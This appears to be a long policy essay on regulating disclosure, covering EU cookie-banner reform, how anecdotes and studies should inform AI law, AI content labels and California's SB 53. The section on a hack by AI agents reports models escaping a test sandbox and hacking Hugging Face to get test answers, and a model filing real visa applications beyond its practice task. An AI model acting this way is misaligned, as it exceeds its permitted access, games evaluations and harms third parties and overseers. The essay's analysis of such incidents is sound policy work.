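Two members of Parliament are in charge of the bill. Ströbele Romero (2026) reports in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that the Social Democrat Marina Kaljurand rejects any compromise on data protection, while Aura Salla of the center-right wants real deregulation. In October they were working through more than 1,500 amendments. Talks with the Council can start only after Parliament has voted.

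### The dispute over browser signals

Google, which sells advertising and owns the most widely used browser, warned in a paper on Article 88b of a "potentially catastrophic effect on the user experience." Heer quotes another Google submission that called for deleting the article because it relied on a "proven-failed architecture." Dachwitz (2026), in *Deutschland und Google wollen Cookie-Banner retten*, recalls that an earlier signal, Do Not Track, failed because the advertising industry ignored it. Article 88b would have made ignoring such a signal illegal for everyone except the media.

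Other opponents worried about who would control the signal. The Capitol Forum quotes Polish diplomats who feared "a competitive advantage for the largest technology entities," meaning the companies that make browsers and operating systems. Advertisers shared this fear and also wanted websites to still be able to ask visitors directly. Google did not support the proposal either, apparently because it did not see enough of an advantage in it.

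Publishers opposed the article even though it exempted them. They expected that people who got used to refusing consent in the browser would also refuse it when a newspaper asked. They also wanted to use legitimate interest for advertising, as AI developers could for training, and one publisher called the difference in treatment "puzzling." BEUC and the EU's data protection authorities objected to the media exemption. The authorities pointed out that advertising companies often process readers' data together with the publisher, so the exemption would help those companies too.

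In *Can we solve the cookie banner problem in the EU?*, Zimmeck reports that lobbyists predicted a loss of a third of advertising revenue, but counters that targeted advertisements raise publishers' revenue by only about 4 percent. Zimmeck founded Global Privacy Control, a browser signal that could become the European standard, so he has an interest in the outcome. The European Publishers Council told The Capitol Forum that advertisers won't pay for ads matched to the page if nobody can measure how the ads perform. The governments' new exemption for measuring such ads partly addresses this objection.

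Supporters of the browser signal organized late. On September 10, three months after Cyprus deleted Article 88b, 19 consumer groups, digital rights organizations, businesses and academic groups published an open letter under the name "Kill the cookie banner." *19 groups ask EU to re-insert the cookie banner fix* (Rijo, 2026) lists BEUC, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the privacy group noyb among them. The signatories called the article the only simplification in the package that would benefit people, and they opposed most of the rest. Zimmeck adds that privacy-friendly browser makers also asked the EU to keep the article. But European Digital Rights, a network of civil society groups, debated internally whether a general "yes" in the browser could ever be the specific consent that the GDPR requires.

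Much of the argument was about what Article 88b would do. Google said a person's choice in the browser would bind every website they visit in Europe. According to PPC Land's *EU Council drops cookie signal after Google lobbying*, noyb replied that Google had invented a central advertising "kill switch" that the Commission never proposed. Dachwitz, too, describes a tool for managing consent separately for each site.

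Zimmeck cites the American experiment's gain of $4.60 a week from browser-level consent, but most of that gain came from answering once for all sites. A tool that asked about each site separately would save less time, so supporters could not claim the full gain for it unless it also let people set a general answer.

American experience shows that websites can obey a browser's privacy signal. Zimmeck counts at least 385,000 that support Global Privacy Control, which has legal force in California, Colorado and several other states. Those states' laws mostly let companies use data until a person objects. The EU requires consent first, which Global Privacy Control cannot express. According to Rijo, a May 2026 study found that the signal could reduce cookie banners in Europe but not eliminate them unless the EU clarified its law.

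### Lobbying and the missing evidence

noyb blames the deletion on Google and on governments that otherwise demand less red tape, including Germany and France. Zimmeck attributes it to intense lobbying by media and advertising groups. Google did ask for the deletion, and the governments did delete the article, but that sequence does not show that one caused the other. Poland had put its own objections in writing by January.

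It is also unclear whether the missing impact assessment decided the matter. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, also regretted that there was "no broader impact assessment," because it thought a better-prepared proposal could have removed more banners. But the whole package lacked an impact assessment, including the article on AI training. In June the draft from the Council of the EU had also dropped that article, for different reasons, and Denmark complained in comments to the Council that "there is not much simplification left." By October the governments had restored the provision on AI training but not the one on browser signals.

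A government worried about effects on fundamental rights had at least as much reason to ask for a study of AI training as of a binding browser signal, even though there is a reasonable argument for treating the two differently. Many companies already rely on legitimate interest to train AI, so the new article would largely settle a legal dispute over existing practice, while a binding browser signal would need new standards and new software on millions of websites.

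### Did the banners help sell the other changes?

Little evidence supports this reading for the AI Act delays. The delays were in a separate bill, so a member of Parliament could vote for them and against every cookie proposal. They also had their own deadline, because the high-risk duties would otherwise have started on August 2. In March, national leaders had asked for an agreement on the AI bill by July and on the rest by the end of the year. Virkkunen's remark about cookies may have created some goodwill toward the package, but there is no way to tell from the votes.

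The case is stronger for the AI training changes, which were in the same bill as the cookie rules and survived when Article 88b did not. In *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security*, the technologist Berjon praises the two cookie articles as good simplification but argues that most of the other data changes, including those on AI training, would mainly benefit large non-European companies.

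Yet governments argued about AI training separately from cookie banners. Spain wanted companies to justify any use of real people's data, and Bulgaria, Latvia and Estonia objected to writing a particular technology into the GDPR. Mario Draghi had called for simpler data rules for AI two months before the omnibus appeared, so the proposal had powerful supporters whose case did not depend on complaints about banners. A researcher could test this reading further by checking whether members of Parliament who complain about banners also support the AI changes, and whether they already did so before November 2025.

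The banners probably helped the package most by increasing the savings the Commission could promise businesses. It promised €5 billion, but without the cookie savings it could have promised only about €2.6 billion.

### A real fault, partly repaired

The other reading is that annoyance with the banners drew attention to a real fault that lawmakers then failed to fix. Audits have found that many banners hide the option to refuse, and in a 2022 evaluation only 3 of 30 national authorities told the Commission that the cookie rule worked well.

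The text the governments agreed on would solve part of the problem, so it is too strong to say the attempt failed. A clear duty to offer one-click refusal would stop sites from hiding the option to refuse, if regulators enforced it, and sites that only count their visitors could drop their banners. But sites that track people for advertising would each still have to ask for consent. Schöttle and Calabro had predicted in December 2025 that even the Commission's full proposal would not end cookie banners soon.

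Lawmakers also could not tell from people's annoyance with banners what to do instead. A website can avoid showing a banner by tracking visitors without asking, as publishers wanted, or by obeying a refusal set in the browser, as noyb wanted. Both remedies remove the banner, so the cookie story supports them equally well. The choice between them depends on how much people value not being tracked and how much websites would lose, and governments said they lacked the evidence to answer those questions.

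Parliament can still restore Article 88b. The 19 groups have asked Kaljurand and Salla to draft a compromise based on amendments members have already proposed.

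## What a compliance anecdote can prove about a new AI law

In March 2026, Bonefeld-Dahl (2026), in *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, described a manufacturer whose production kept shutting down at night because animals set off the safety sensors. The company developed an AI camera that could tell people from other objects. It abandoned the project after looking at the requirements of the EU's AI Act, which included technical documentation, penetration testing and monitoring after sale. Bonefeld-Dahl heads DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association that represents technology companies and wanted lighter duties for makers of machinery.

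If the story is true, it proves that the Act can stop a useful product, and it refutes the claim that the law has no drawbacks. It also suggests that a law can discourage a project before any regulator enforces it, since the Act's duties for high-risk AI had not taken effect in March 2026. But Bonefeld-Dahl does not name the company or say what compliance would have cost, so nobody can check whether the camera would otherwise have succeeded. She mentions "several cases" like it, but not how many companies considered the same duties and went ahead.

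### How far one story should move a belief

Bayes' rule is the standard way to calculate how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. The change depends on how much more likely the evidence is if the belief is true than if it is false.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bad labeling law puts an absurd label on one product in ten, and a good one on one product in 1,000. If 3,000 products carry labels, even the good law has a 95 percent chance of producing at least one absurd label (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰). Under the bad law an absurd label is practically certain, say 99 percent. Someone who starts out thinking the law is 50 percent likely to be bad, and then hears a true story about an absurd label, should now believe:

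(0.5 × 0.99) ÷ (0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 51 percent

The story has moved the belief that the law is bad by one percentage point. A study result that is four times as likely under a bad law as under a good one would move that belief from 50 to 80 percent, since (0.5 × 4) ÷ (0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.8.

The story is weak evidence because people searched 3,000 products for it, or waited for it to turn up. If someone had picked one product at random and found the same absurd label, the belief that the law is bad should rise from 50 to 99 percent, because the chance of that result would be one in ten under the bad law and one in 1,000 under the good one. So it makes sense to ask how a storyteller found a case before arguing about its details. Finding a story after a long search adds very little to the case against the law, but by the same numbers, finding none should lower the belief to 17 percent.

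A story adds no evidence about how often something happens for someone who has already seen a study that counted it. In *The impact of anecdotal information on medical decision-making*, Jaramillo, Horne and Goldwater (2019) told participants about a trial in which vitamin B-12 injections relieved chronic headaches for 87.3 percent of 1,000 patients. Some participants also read about Jamie, a patient in the trial whose headaches continued. Jamie was one of the 127 failures already included in the statistic, yet people who read about her rated the treatment as less effective than people who saw the statistic alone. Adding a story about a patient who recovered did not reliably reverse this effect. A picture showing the results for the whole trial helped, but did not reliably reverse it either.

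Similarly, once a crawler has counted how many cookie banners hide the refusal button, another example may illustrate the count but should not change anyone's estimate of how common the practice is.

### What people can see

Anecdotes also depend on what people notice. People see a warning on a product or a panel on a website, but they don't see the ingredient a manufacturer removed or the data a site stopped collecting.

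Two hypothetical warning laws each affect 1,000 manufacturers. Under the first, 900 remove a harmful chemical and 100 print a needless warning. Under the second, 100 remove the chemical and 900 print the warning. The first law does far more good, but 100 needless warnings still give newspapers plenty of examples to report, so both laws could end up with the same reputation.

Some costs are just as hard to see. Nobody misses an app that its developer never released, and the abandoned AI camera became known only because the company told its trade association. Counting invisible effects therefore doesn't always strengthen the case for regulation. Anecdotes best capture small nuisances that many people experience, and they tend to miss large gains and losses that nobody experiences as an event.

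People will probably complain more about unnecessary AI content labels than about missing ones, even if missing labels are the bigger problem. Viewers can see an "AI" tag on a lightly retouched holiday photograph and object to it, but they won't notice that a convincing fake is missing its tag unless they already know the picture is fake.

### What studies miss

Studies also miss things, because researchers measure what they can count, and they take years to appear. The EU rewrote its cookie rule in 2009, but Christine Utz and colleagues published their large field test of banner designs in 2019, and the American experiment that timed people's clicks came out in 2025. Someone who complained in 2012 that the banners were tiresome and wasted time was right about the nuisance, even with little research to cite.

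Delay matters more when the subject changes quickly. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues collected the data for *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* in 2024 and published the paper in February 2026. They warn that reactions to AI may change as people become more familiar with it.

A legislator who waits for good studies may leave a real problem alone for a decade. Some complaints deserve belief before then. People can reliably report what irritates them, so if thousands independently say that a notice wastes their time, it almost certainly does. They are much less reliable on whether the notice has reduced tracking, because tracking happens on computers they cannot see.

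### Lawsuit stories and court records

Americans had a similar argument about lawsuits in the 1980s. Galanter's *The Day After the Litigation Explosion* quotes Senator Mitch McConnell's 1986 claim that "everyone is suing everyone, and most are getting big money." That year the National Center for State Courts compared court records from 1978 and 1984. In the states with usable figures, lawsuits over injuries and similar harms had risen by 9 percent, while the population had grown by 8 percent.

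Galanter, a law professor at the University of Wisconsin, spent years comparing such claims with data. By 1998 he had concluded that much of what Americans believed about their courts was exaggerated or wrong, and that publishing the evidence had done little to change those beliefs. The popular stories were about individuals suing companies, but Galanter reports in *An Oil Strike in Hell* that businesses' share of spending on legal services rose from 39 to 51 percent between 1967 and 1992, while individuals' share fell from 55 to 40 percent.

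The most famous of these stories is about a woman who spilled McDonald's coffee on herself and won millions. Stella Liebeck, aged 79, was a passenger in a parked car in Albuquerque in 1992 when the coffee spilled into her lap, causing third-degree burns that needed skin grafts. She first asked McDonald's for about $20,000, and the company offered $800. At trial in 1994, the jury heard that McDonald's had received about 700 earlier complaints of burns. The jury awarded her $160,000 in compensation and $2.7 million in punitive damages, but the judge cut the punitive damages to $480,000. The two sides then settled for an undisclosed amount.

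The details make the verdict far easier to understand, but a single case, serious or silly, cannot show whether most lawsuits are justified. Even the 700 complaints do not give a rate of injury without the number of cups sold. McDonald's argued that the complaints were very few compared with the billions of cups it had sold, while Liebeck's lawyers argued that 700 burns were enough to warn the company of a danger. Both arguments are reasonable, because the first is about how often the coffee hurt people and the second is about what McDonald's knew.

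Court records have gaps too. In a comment on Galanter's work, Saks pointed out that a legal system also goes wrong when someone with a good claim never sues, or when an innocent defendant pays to defend or settle a bad one. Data on these errors were not readily available. A modest rise in lawsuits therefore refutes the claim that "everyone is suing everyone," but does not show that the courts treated people fairly. A business owner who told of paying off a baseless claim might have been describing a common problem that the records missed.

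### The cookie-banner argument, premise by premise

"This AI law will be another cookie banner" is a prediction based on one case. To test it, one has to spell out why cookie banners disappointed people and check whether the same reasons apply to the new law. The argument needs roughly four premises:

1. People meet the notice so often that they stop paying attention to it.
2. The law's protection depends on a choice that each person makes in response.
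3. Companies gain when the notice works badly.
4. Regulators do too little to stop them.

If all four conditions hold, people get the nuisance and little of the protection. All four held for cookie banners for many years, although banners have improved where regulators were active.

The argument weakens if any premise fails. If protection does not depend on people's choices, the law can still work when they ignore the notice. For example, a manufacturer may remove a chemical to avoid a Proposition 65 warning. If regulators act, companies may have to fix a bad design even though they profit from it. A critic therefore has to show that the premises hold for the new law, not just that it involves a notice.

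### AI content labels in Europe

EU rules divide responsibility for labeling AI content among three groups. Companies that build generative AI must put machine-readable marks in its output. People who use AI to make deepfakes must tell viewers that the content is AI-generated, though the AI Act exempts those acting in a purely personal capacity. A separate law, the Digital Services Act, covers social media platforms. It requires the largest ones to reduce risks such as those to elections and public security, and lists prominent labels as one way to do so. *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (2026) identifies the question of who triggers a label as one of the main difficulties.

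How often people see AI labels depends on the platform. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, collected 10,722 posts from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in late August 2026. Among posts they found by searching for words such as "flood" and "war," 19 percent had an AI label on Instagram, 11 percent on TikTok, 5 percent on YouTube and 1 percent on X. Instagram's share is probably high enough for people to stop noticing the labels. These posts came from selected searches, so the shares don't apply to everything on a platform.

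People react to AI labels in the laboratory. In *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), labels changed how people explored a face after first looking at it, but did not clearly change how soon they first looked. *Towards Gaze-Informed AI Disclosure Interfaces* (2026) tested notices on news articles and found that one-line notices made readers work harder, with longer pauses and more eye movements. Longer explanations did not, apparently because a single line left readers wondering what the AI had done. So the labels that look least burdensome may demand more attention. But a laboratory session cannot show whether people learn to ignore a label, which could take months of scrolling.

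The second premise mostly doesn't hold for AI labels, because viewers don't have to click on them. A label takes less of the viewer's time than a cookie banner and creates no false record of consent. Its value depends on what viewers conclude from it, and experiments on that have produced mixed results.

Labeling content as AI-generated can make people doubt it more. Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, showed 7,579 Americans social media posts with misleading AI images. In their first experiment, an "AI-generated" label lowered belief in a post's claim by 0.14 standard deviations, a small effect. In the second, a label that also warned that the image could mislead people lowered it by 0.34. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found, in a nationally representative sample of British adults, that a label made information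 seem less accurate whether the text argued for one side or was balanced.

Gallegos and colleagues found that labeling a message as AI-written did not significantly change how persuasive it was. They gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some that an expert AI model had written it, some that a human expert had, and the rest nothing about the author. The messages moved opinions by almost 10 points on a 100-point scale, and 92 percent of those who got a label believed it. Given the margin of error, the AI label could have reduced the shift in opinion by at most about 2 points compared with no label. The researchers had removed factual errors from the messages, and the word "expert" may have made the AI sound more trustworthy, so a plain label on worse text could have a different effect.

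Even an explicit warning does not fully cancel the effect of a convincing video. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) made a deepfake of a fictional local official admitting to a bribe for *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*. In their second experiment, viewers rated his guilt from −3 to +3. The average was −0.29 when noise hid the confession, 2.14 when viewers saw the deepfake without a warning, and 0.62 when they first read that it was a deepfake. The warning therefore removed about 60 percent of the video's effect. Many viewers relied on the confession even though they believed the warning. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that using a fictional official is a limitation, since participants may have guessed that he was guilty in the story, whatever they thought of the video.

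A notice can also fail because it tells people what they already know. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues had 2,610 people talk about a real personal conflict to a chatbot instructed to take the user's side. A permanent banner reading "This chatbot is AI, not human" had no detectable effect. A stronger banner, warning that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong, lowered people's trust in the chatbot, but they were still just as sure they were in the right and no more willing to make amends.

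Whether these results count against labels depends on what labels are for. The AI Act requires companies to inform people, and a label has done that when 92 percent of readers believe it. Someone who expects labels to protect voters from propaganda would call the same result a failure.

The experiments also show a danger that the cookie comparison does not suggest. LeeYouk (2026) reports in *Unspectacular Feed* that the study *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) found AI labels made people more likely to believe false claims illustrated with ordinary, unlabeled photographs. Labels also made people more skeptical of true claims illustrated with labeled AI images. This matters because many deepfakes are unlabeled. Of the 43 that Rijsbosch and colleagues found through searches on sensitive subjects, only 14 had a label from the platform. If viewers take a missing label as a sign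 of authenticity, the 14 labels could make the other 29 deepfakes more convincing.

In *California's AI Transparency Law Is a Misstep Other States Should Avoid*, Omaar predicted something similar about the free detection tools that California requires. Each tool recognizes only its own company's output, so a user could run a fake through a dozen of them, get only negative results and conclude that it was real. Omaar's argument doesn't depend on an anecdote, because it follows from how the tools work.

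The third premise, that companies gain from a bad design, has some support. Carney and colleagues used TikTok data and eight experiments to show that people engage less with posts that disclose the use of AI, partly because they think the creator made less effort. A Copenhagen Business School study described in Sørensen's *AI labels reduce social media engagement* found the largest drop for emotional posts. One of the two creators LeeYouk interviewed had not disclosed small AI edits for fear that viewers would scroll past. In the experiments by Wittenberg and colleagues, however, the "AI-generated" label barely changed whether people said they would share a post, though they may act differently in practice.

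Creators and platforms therefore have a reason to make labels inconspicuous. On Instagram, 40 percent of the labels that Rijsbosch and colleagues found were visible only in the post's description, which takes a click or two to open. This resembles a cookie banner with "Reject" hidden in the settings, but the incentive is weaker because hiding an AI label only avoids a loss of engagement, while a bad cookie banner gives a company data it can use to sell advertising.

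The rules are only a few months old, so it is too early to judge enforcement. The platforms could clearly do more with the marks that already exist. Rijsbosch and colleagues used ten AI tools to make 17 images and videos, 15 of which carried detectable marks, and uploaded them to the platforms that accepted each format. The platforms labeled 36 of the 59 uploads, or 61 percent. Instagram labeled 82 percent, compared with 14 percent in an earlier test by the publication Indicator. The two tests used different files, but labeling seems to be improving faster than cookie banners did in their first years.

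### California's reports from AI developers

At first sight, SB 53, California's law on the most powerful AI models, fits the cookie argument even less well. Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* summarizes its main duties. Large developers must publish how they apply recognized safety standards. Before releasing a new model, they must report on its abilities, its limits and the results of their risk assessments. They must also tell the California Office of Emergency Services about a safety incident within fifteen days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger to the public.

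None of this shows users a notice or asks them to choose anything, so the first two premises fail. The readers who matter are state officials, researchers, journalists and rival companies. They do not need to read a report every time they open a chatbot, and one expert who spots a weak risk assessment can alert everyone else. Evidence that people click through banners without reading them is irrelevant to this kind of law.

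The other two premises are harder to dismiss. A developer writes its own report and may prefer a vague one. According to the Stanford article, SB 53 does not define an adequate risk assessment or forbid the release of a model that fails one. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company at the law's $500 million threshold for a large developer. The GDPR's maximum fine of four percent would be $20 million for the same company.

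The state also needs people who can judge the reports. Nebhnani, in *Is this the Ceiling or the Beginning?*, quotes David Evan Harris of the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, who says the law's effectiveness will depend on whether three state agencies have the capacity to evaluate what they receive. The most likely failure is therefore that the agencies receive polished reports that no one examines. Klonick's worry about merely formal compliance applies here, but her evidence about people clicking on banners does not.

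The Stanford article supports its doubts by saying that financial disclosure did not prevent the 2008 crash, environmental impact statements have not stopped ecological damage, and nutrition labels have not solved obesity. These are compliance anecdotes in favor of stricter regulation, and they lack a counterfactual too. Nutrition labels may have reduced obesity without ending it, and continued obesity does not show whether they did.

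However, individual cases could be unusually informative about SB 53 because it covers so few companies. The Stanford article names five that the law is likely to cover. At the invented rates from the labeling example, with one chance of an absurd result per company, a bad law would produce at least one such result 41 percent of the time and a good law 0.5 percent of the time. A single true story would then raise the probability that the law is bad from 50 percent to 99 percent. In practice each company will file many reports, so the effect would be smaller. But the calculation shows why a story about one of five companies deserves more attention than a story about one of 3,000 products.

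### A number without its study

Statistics can spread the way stories do. Galanter describes a belief that people challenge 80 percent of the US Environmental Protection Agency's rules in court. It started with speeches by a former head of the agency in the early 1980s and later appeared in news reports, scholarly books and the agency's own training manuals. When the legal scholar Cary Coglianese checked the records, he found that the real share was much lower.

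In April 2021 the European Commission published its draft of the AI Act together with a study by the think tank CEPS and two consulting firms. The study estimated that complying could add 17 percent to the cost of an AI system. That summer the Center for Data Innovation, an American think tank, published an estimate that sounded much larger. Mueller's *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* put the cost to the European economy at €31 billion over five years and predicted that AI investment would fall by almost 20 percent.

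CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) replied that the Center had misused its study. The Center had probably multiplied the 17 percent by all expected spending on AI, but the main duties applied only to high-risk systems, which CEPS assumed to be 10 percent of the total. Correcting this alone would reduce the €31 billion to about €3.1 billion. The 17 percent figure also applied to a company that did nothing the law required, while many companies already tested their systems for accuracy and kept records.

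The Center thus dropped the denominator, which was high-risk systems rather than all AI, and the counterfactual, which was what companies would have done anyway. A compliance anecdote leaves out the same two things. Mario Draghi's remark that the GDPR raised data costs by 20 percent had a similar weakness, since it didn't mention that data is a small part of most firms' total costs.

*AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, Mueller's press release for the report, also warned that a small or medium-sized company with a high-risk system could pay up to €400,000. CEPS suspected that the Center had added €330,000, the top estimate for setting up a quality management system, to €71,400, the yearly cost of maintaining one. A company that already had such a system would not pay the setup cost again.

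CEPS was defending its own work, which the Commission had paid for, and it conceded that the true costs could be higher or lower. Like the Center, DataGuidance read the study broadly, with a headline that put the cost of compliance at 17 percent of everything invested in AI. *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?*, by Haataja and Bryson, examined both sides and dealt mostly with the Commission's analysis. All of these estimates concerned the 2021 draft, before lawmakers added rules for general-purpose AI, so none gives the cost of the law that the EU adopted.

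The numbers were still circulating five years later. The article in which Bonefeld-Dahl told the story of the AI camera has "€31bn" in its headline, but the text neither repeats the figure nor gives a source for it. The article also says, without a source, that compliance costs could reduce AI investment by 20 percent. In the same article, DIGITALEUROPE itself estimates that complying with the AI Act costs €3.3 billion a year. At that rate, the total would take more than nine years to reach €31 billion.

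Readers can check the article's claims where it gives sources. It says a small company could face initial costs of up to €600,000, followed by as much as €150,000 a year. The footnote breaks the €600,000 down into €200,000 for certification, €100,000 for staff and €300,000 in annual operating costs. At least half of the "initial" cost is therefore annual, much like the sum CEPS objected to in 2021.

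## Ways to weigh stories and studies when writing AI law

A legislator who hears a striking story about a law, or about an AI system, can ask six questions before deciding what to do about it:

1. Did it happen?
2. Which provision of the law caused it, or which missing provision allowed it?
3. Who chose the form it took?
4. Out of how many cases does it come?
5. Compared with what?
6. Would a different design have avoided it?

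The question "out of how many" is about the denominator, and "compared with what" is about the counterfactual. The questions about provision, form and design are the most useful for drafting, because the answers show which part of a law needs changing.

This list is untested, but there is some evidence that similar aids help. Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, cite experiments in which group deliberation, training in statistics and decision aids each had some success in helping officials interpret research. For claims about what an AI system can do, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Claims About AI*, recommend a shorter list: what exactly someone is claiming, what they tested, and whether the two match. Any such list fails if officials ask for the denominator only for stories from the other side.

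### A cookie-banner claim

Suppose a witness tells a committee that the GDPR filled the web with consent pop-ups that waste people's time and protect nobody. A 2026 crawl from Britain did find a pop-up on about half of the sites that loaded. But the duty to ask for consent comes from the ePrivacy Directive. The GDPR only raised the standard for valid consent, and companies chose the designs.

The same crawl provides a denominator of 1,058 banners, a third of which had no direct way to refuse. On average, sites sent far fewer requests to known trackers after the crawler refused cookies than after it accepted them, so the "protect nobody" claim is wrong, though what the web would look like without the law is still unknown. A "Reject" button on every banner would help people who want to refuse but would save little time, whereas a single choice in the browser would save most of the time people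 spend on banners.

The complaint about wasted time is therefore valid, and the main cause is that every site asks for cookie consent. A legislator who came to the hearing ready to repeal the GDPR would instead have a reason to amend the cookie rule.

### A hack by AI agents

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI said its own models were responsible. Arnold and Llerena explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026) that OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking skills in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to have no internet access. The models used an unknown software flaw to get online, then hacked Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. California's SB 53, which requires AI developers to report serious incidents, did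 not apply, and critics took this as proof that the law was too weak.

The hack itself is not in doubt, because the victim and the company responsible both described it. Two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, found that about 700 agents had joined the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. But OpenAI let them examine only 18 days of activity, and they agreed not to examine its safeguards or its response. What the agents did is therefore much better established than how careless the company was.

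SB 53 requires reports of four kinds of "critical safety incident." Three involve actual harm, such as injury or death. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena doubted that the hack met all of these conditions, and a state emergency official told legislators in August that it "did not meet the threshold." The definition explains why OpenAI had no duty to report the hack, but not why the hack happened.

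OpenAI built the sandbox and chose to switch off the filters that normally block hacking. California's legislators chose the narrow definition of an incident, which the laws in New York and Illinois also use.

Nobody outside the companies knows how many such tests they run, so outsiders can't calculate how often hacks like this one occur. The same problem affects other incidents. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes a model that Anthropic had told to fill out a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website, and over several months it submitted 20 incomplete visa applications. The department processed none of them. Twenty such submissions in 50 tests would suggest a far more common problem than 20 in 50 million.

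For comparison, critics point to SB 1047, an earlier bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. It would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut a model down. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the hack. He may be right about its wording, but it is harder to say whether the bill would have prevented the hack, because an audited company can still build an insecure sandbox.

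A different reporting rule would at least have produced a report. Arnold and Llerena want companies to report events that are unexpected, that reveal advanced abilities in a dangerous field, or that expose a safety failure, even if nobody was hurt. To limit the burden on companies, they suggest periodic reports for most events, and a short initial notice when writing a full report would interfere with fixing the problem. Preventing another hack would require a different kind of rule, one that covers how companies contain models during tests.

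One incident was enough to show the gap in SB 53, because the question was what the law's wording covers. It would take many more cases to show that models often escape or that a stricter law would stop them.

### Testing a notice before requiring it

Governments have tested notices on the public before, and at least one test prevented a mistake. In 2002, the US Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed that mortgage brokers tell customers how much lenders paid them. The Federal Trade Commission tested the notice on more than 500 recent mortgage borrowers. About nine in ten could identify the cheaper of two loans without the notice, but only about two-thirds could with it, because many mistook the broker's payment for an extra cost. The department redesigned its form and tested new versions before adopting one in 2008.

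A test can also show that a new notice is an improvement. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau tried its simplified mortgage forms on 858 people in 2013. They did about 29 percent better on questions about the loans than people who used the old forms.

A mortgage applicant reads the form once, with a lot of money at stake, while someone scrolling through social media may pass dozens of AI labels a day. A test of AI labels would therefore have to run for weeks to detect whether people stop noticing them. It should also measure what people conclude about pictures without a label, since some experiments suggest that labels make unlabeled fakes more believable. People may understand a notice and still be no safer, so a good test result is a reason to try the rule but doesn't prove that it will work.

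### Trial introductions and baselines

When a government introduces a rule for some companies before others, those still waiting can serve as a comparison group. In 2005 the US Securities and Exchange Commission did the reverse, lifting an old limit on short selling (betting that a share price will fall) for every third stock on a ranked list of large companies and keeping it for the rest. The commission found little sign that the limit was doing much good, and abolished it for all stocks in 2007. In 2010, after the financial crisis, it brought back a narrower version. The trial had taken place in a fairly calm market, so it provided little evidence about the limit's effects in a panic.

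The EU has staggered the start of one of its AI rules, apparently without meaning to. Companies whose generative AI was on the market before August 2, 2026, had until December 2 to put machine-readable marks in its output, while newer systems had to comply from the start. Researchers can now check whether marking by the older systems improved around December 2 and whether marking by the newer ones changed at the same time. The small August test that found marks on 15 of 17 files is a rough baseline. The deadlines weren't assigned at random, so other differences between old and new systems could affect the result.

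Delaying a rule for half the companies leaves their customers without its protection. The delay is easier to justify for a labeling rule of uncertain value than for a rule against an immediate danger.

A *baseline*, a measurement taken before a law starts, is cheaper than a trial. Martin Degeling and colleagues began checking 500 popular websites in each EU country in December 2017, five months before the GDPR became enforceable. The share with a cookie notice rose from about 46 percent in January 2018 to 62 percent at the end of May. Without the January figure, researchers might have attributed the full 62 percent to the GDPR.

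Meg Schwarzman, a physician and Proposition 65 researcher who worked on the study of chemicals in Americans' bodies, told the Silent Spring Institute that chemicals laws should "require before-and-after testing." She also wants more money for state monitoring. A single baseline measurement would not be enough, because several chemicals in her study may have been declining before California listed them, and only a series of measurements can show that.

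### Reviews and impact assessments

Lawmakers can schedule a review in the law itself, but a review doesn't guarantee that the law's problems will be fixed. The European Commission evaluated the cookie rule and in 2017 proposed a replacement, which it abandoned in 2025 because lawmakers could not agree on it. The GDPR's first scheduled review, in 2020, had a better result. It found that national regulators handled cross-border complaints slowly and inconsistently. The Commission proposed a fix in 2023, and the EU adopted it in 2025.

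A stronger version is a sunset clause, under which a law expires unless legislators renew it. This forces them to decide, but a deadlocked legislature could let a law that works expire.

SB 53 requires California's technology department to recommend updates to the law's main definitions every year, starting in January 2027. In November 2026, before that schedule began and after dozens of incidents in which AI models had escaped their test environments, the state published recommendations from a review that Newsom had ordered. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists wider incident reporting, safety standards set by the state, independent testing, and a power to order an emergency shutdown. The state could also limit AI systems that design their own successors. The Hugging Face hack directly supports wider reporting,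 but it is much weaker evidence for the limit on self-improving AI, which needs separate arguments.

An impact assessment compares the likely effects of several options before lawmakers choose one. For the AI Act, the Commission compared options ranging from voluntary labels to binding duties for every AI system. Its internal review board rejected the first version of the assessment in December 2020 and accepted a revised one in March 2021. The Commission's final draft limited most binding duties to high-risk uses, which made it far cheaper than regulating all AI.

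Then ChatGPT appeared, and lawmakers added rules for general-purpose AI that the assessment had not covered. An assessment describes the bill only as it stood at the time of writing. The European Parliament and the Council promised in 2016 to assess their own major amendments, but only when they consider it necessary. Governments can also ask for assessments selectively, as they did when they dropped the browser signal for cookies partly because it lacked one.

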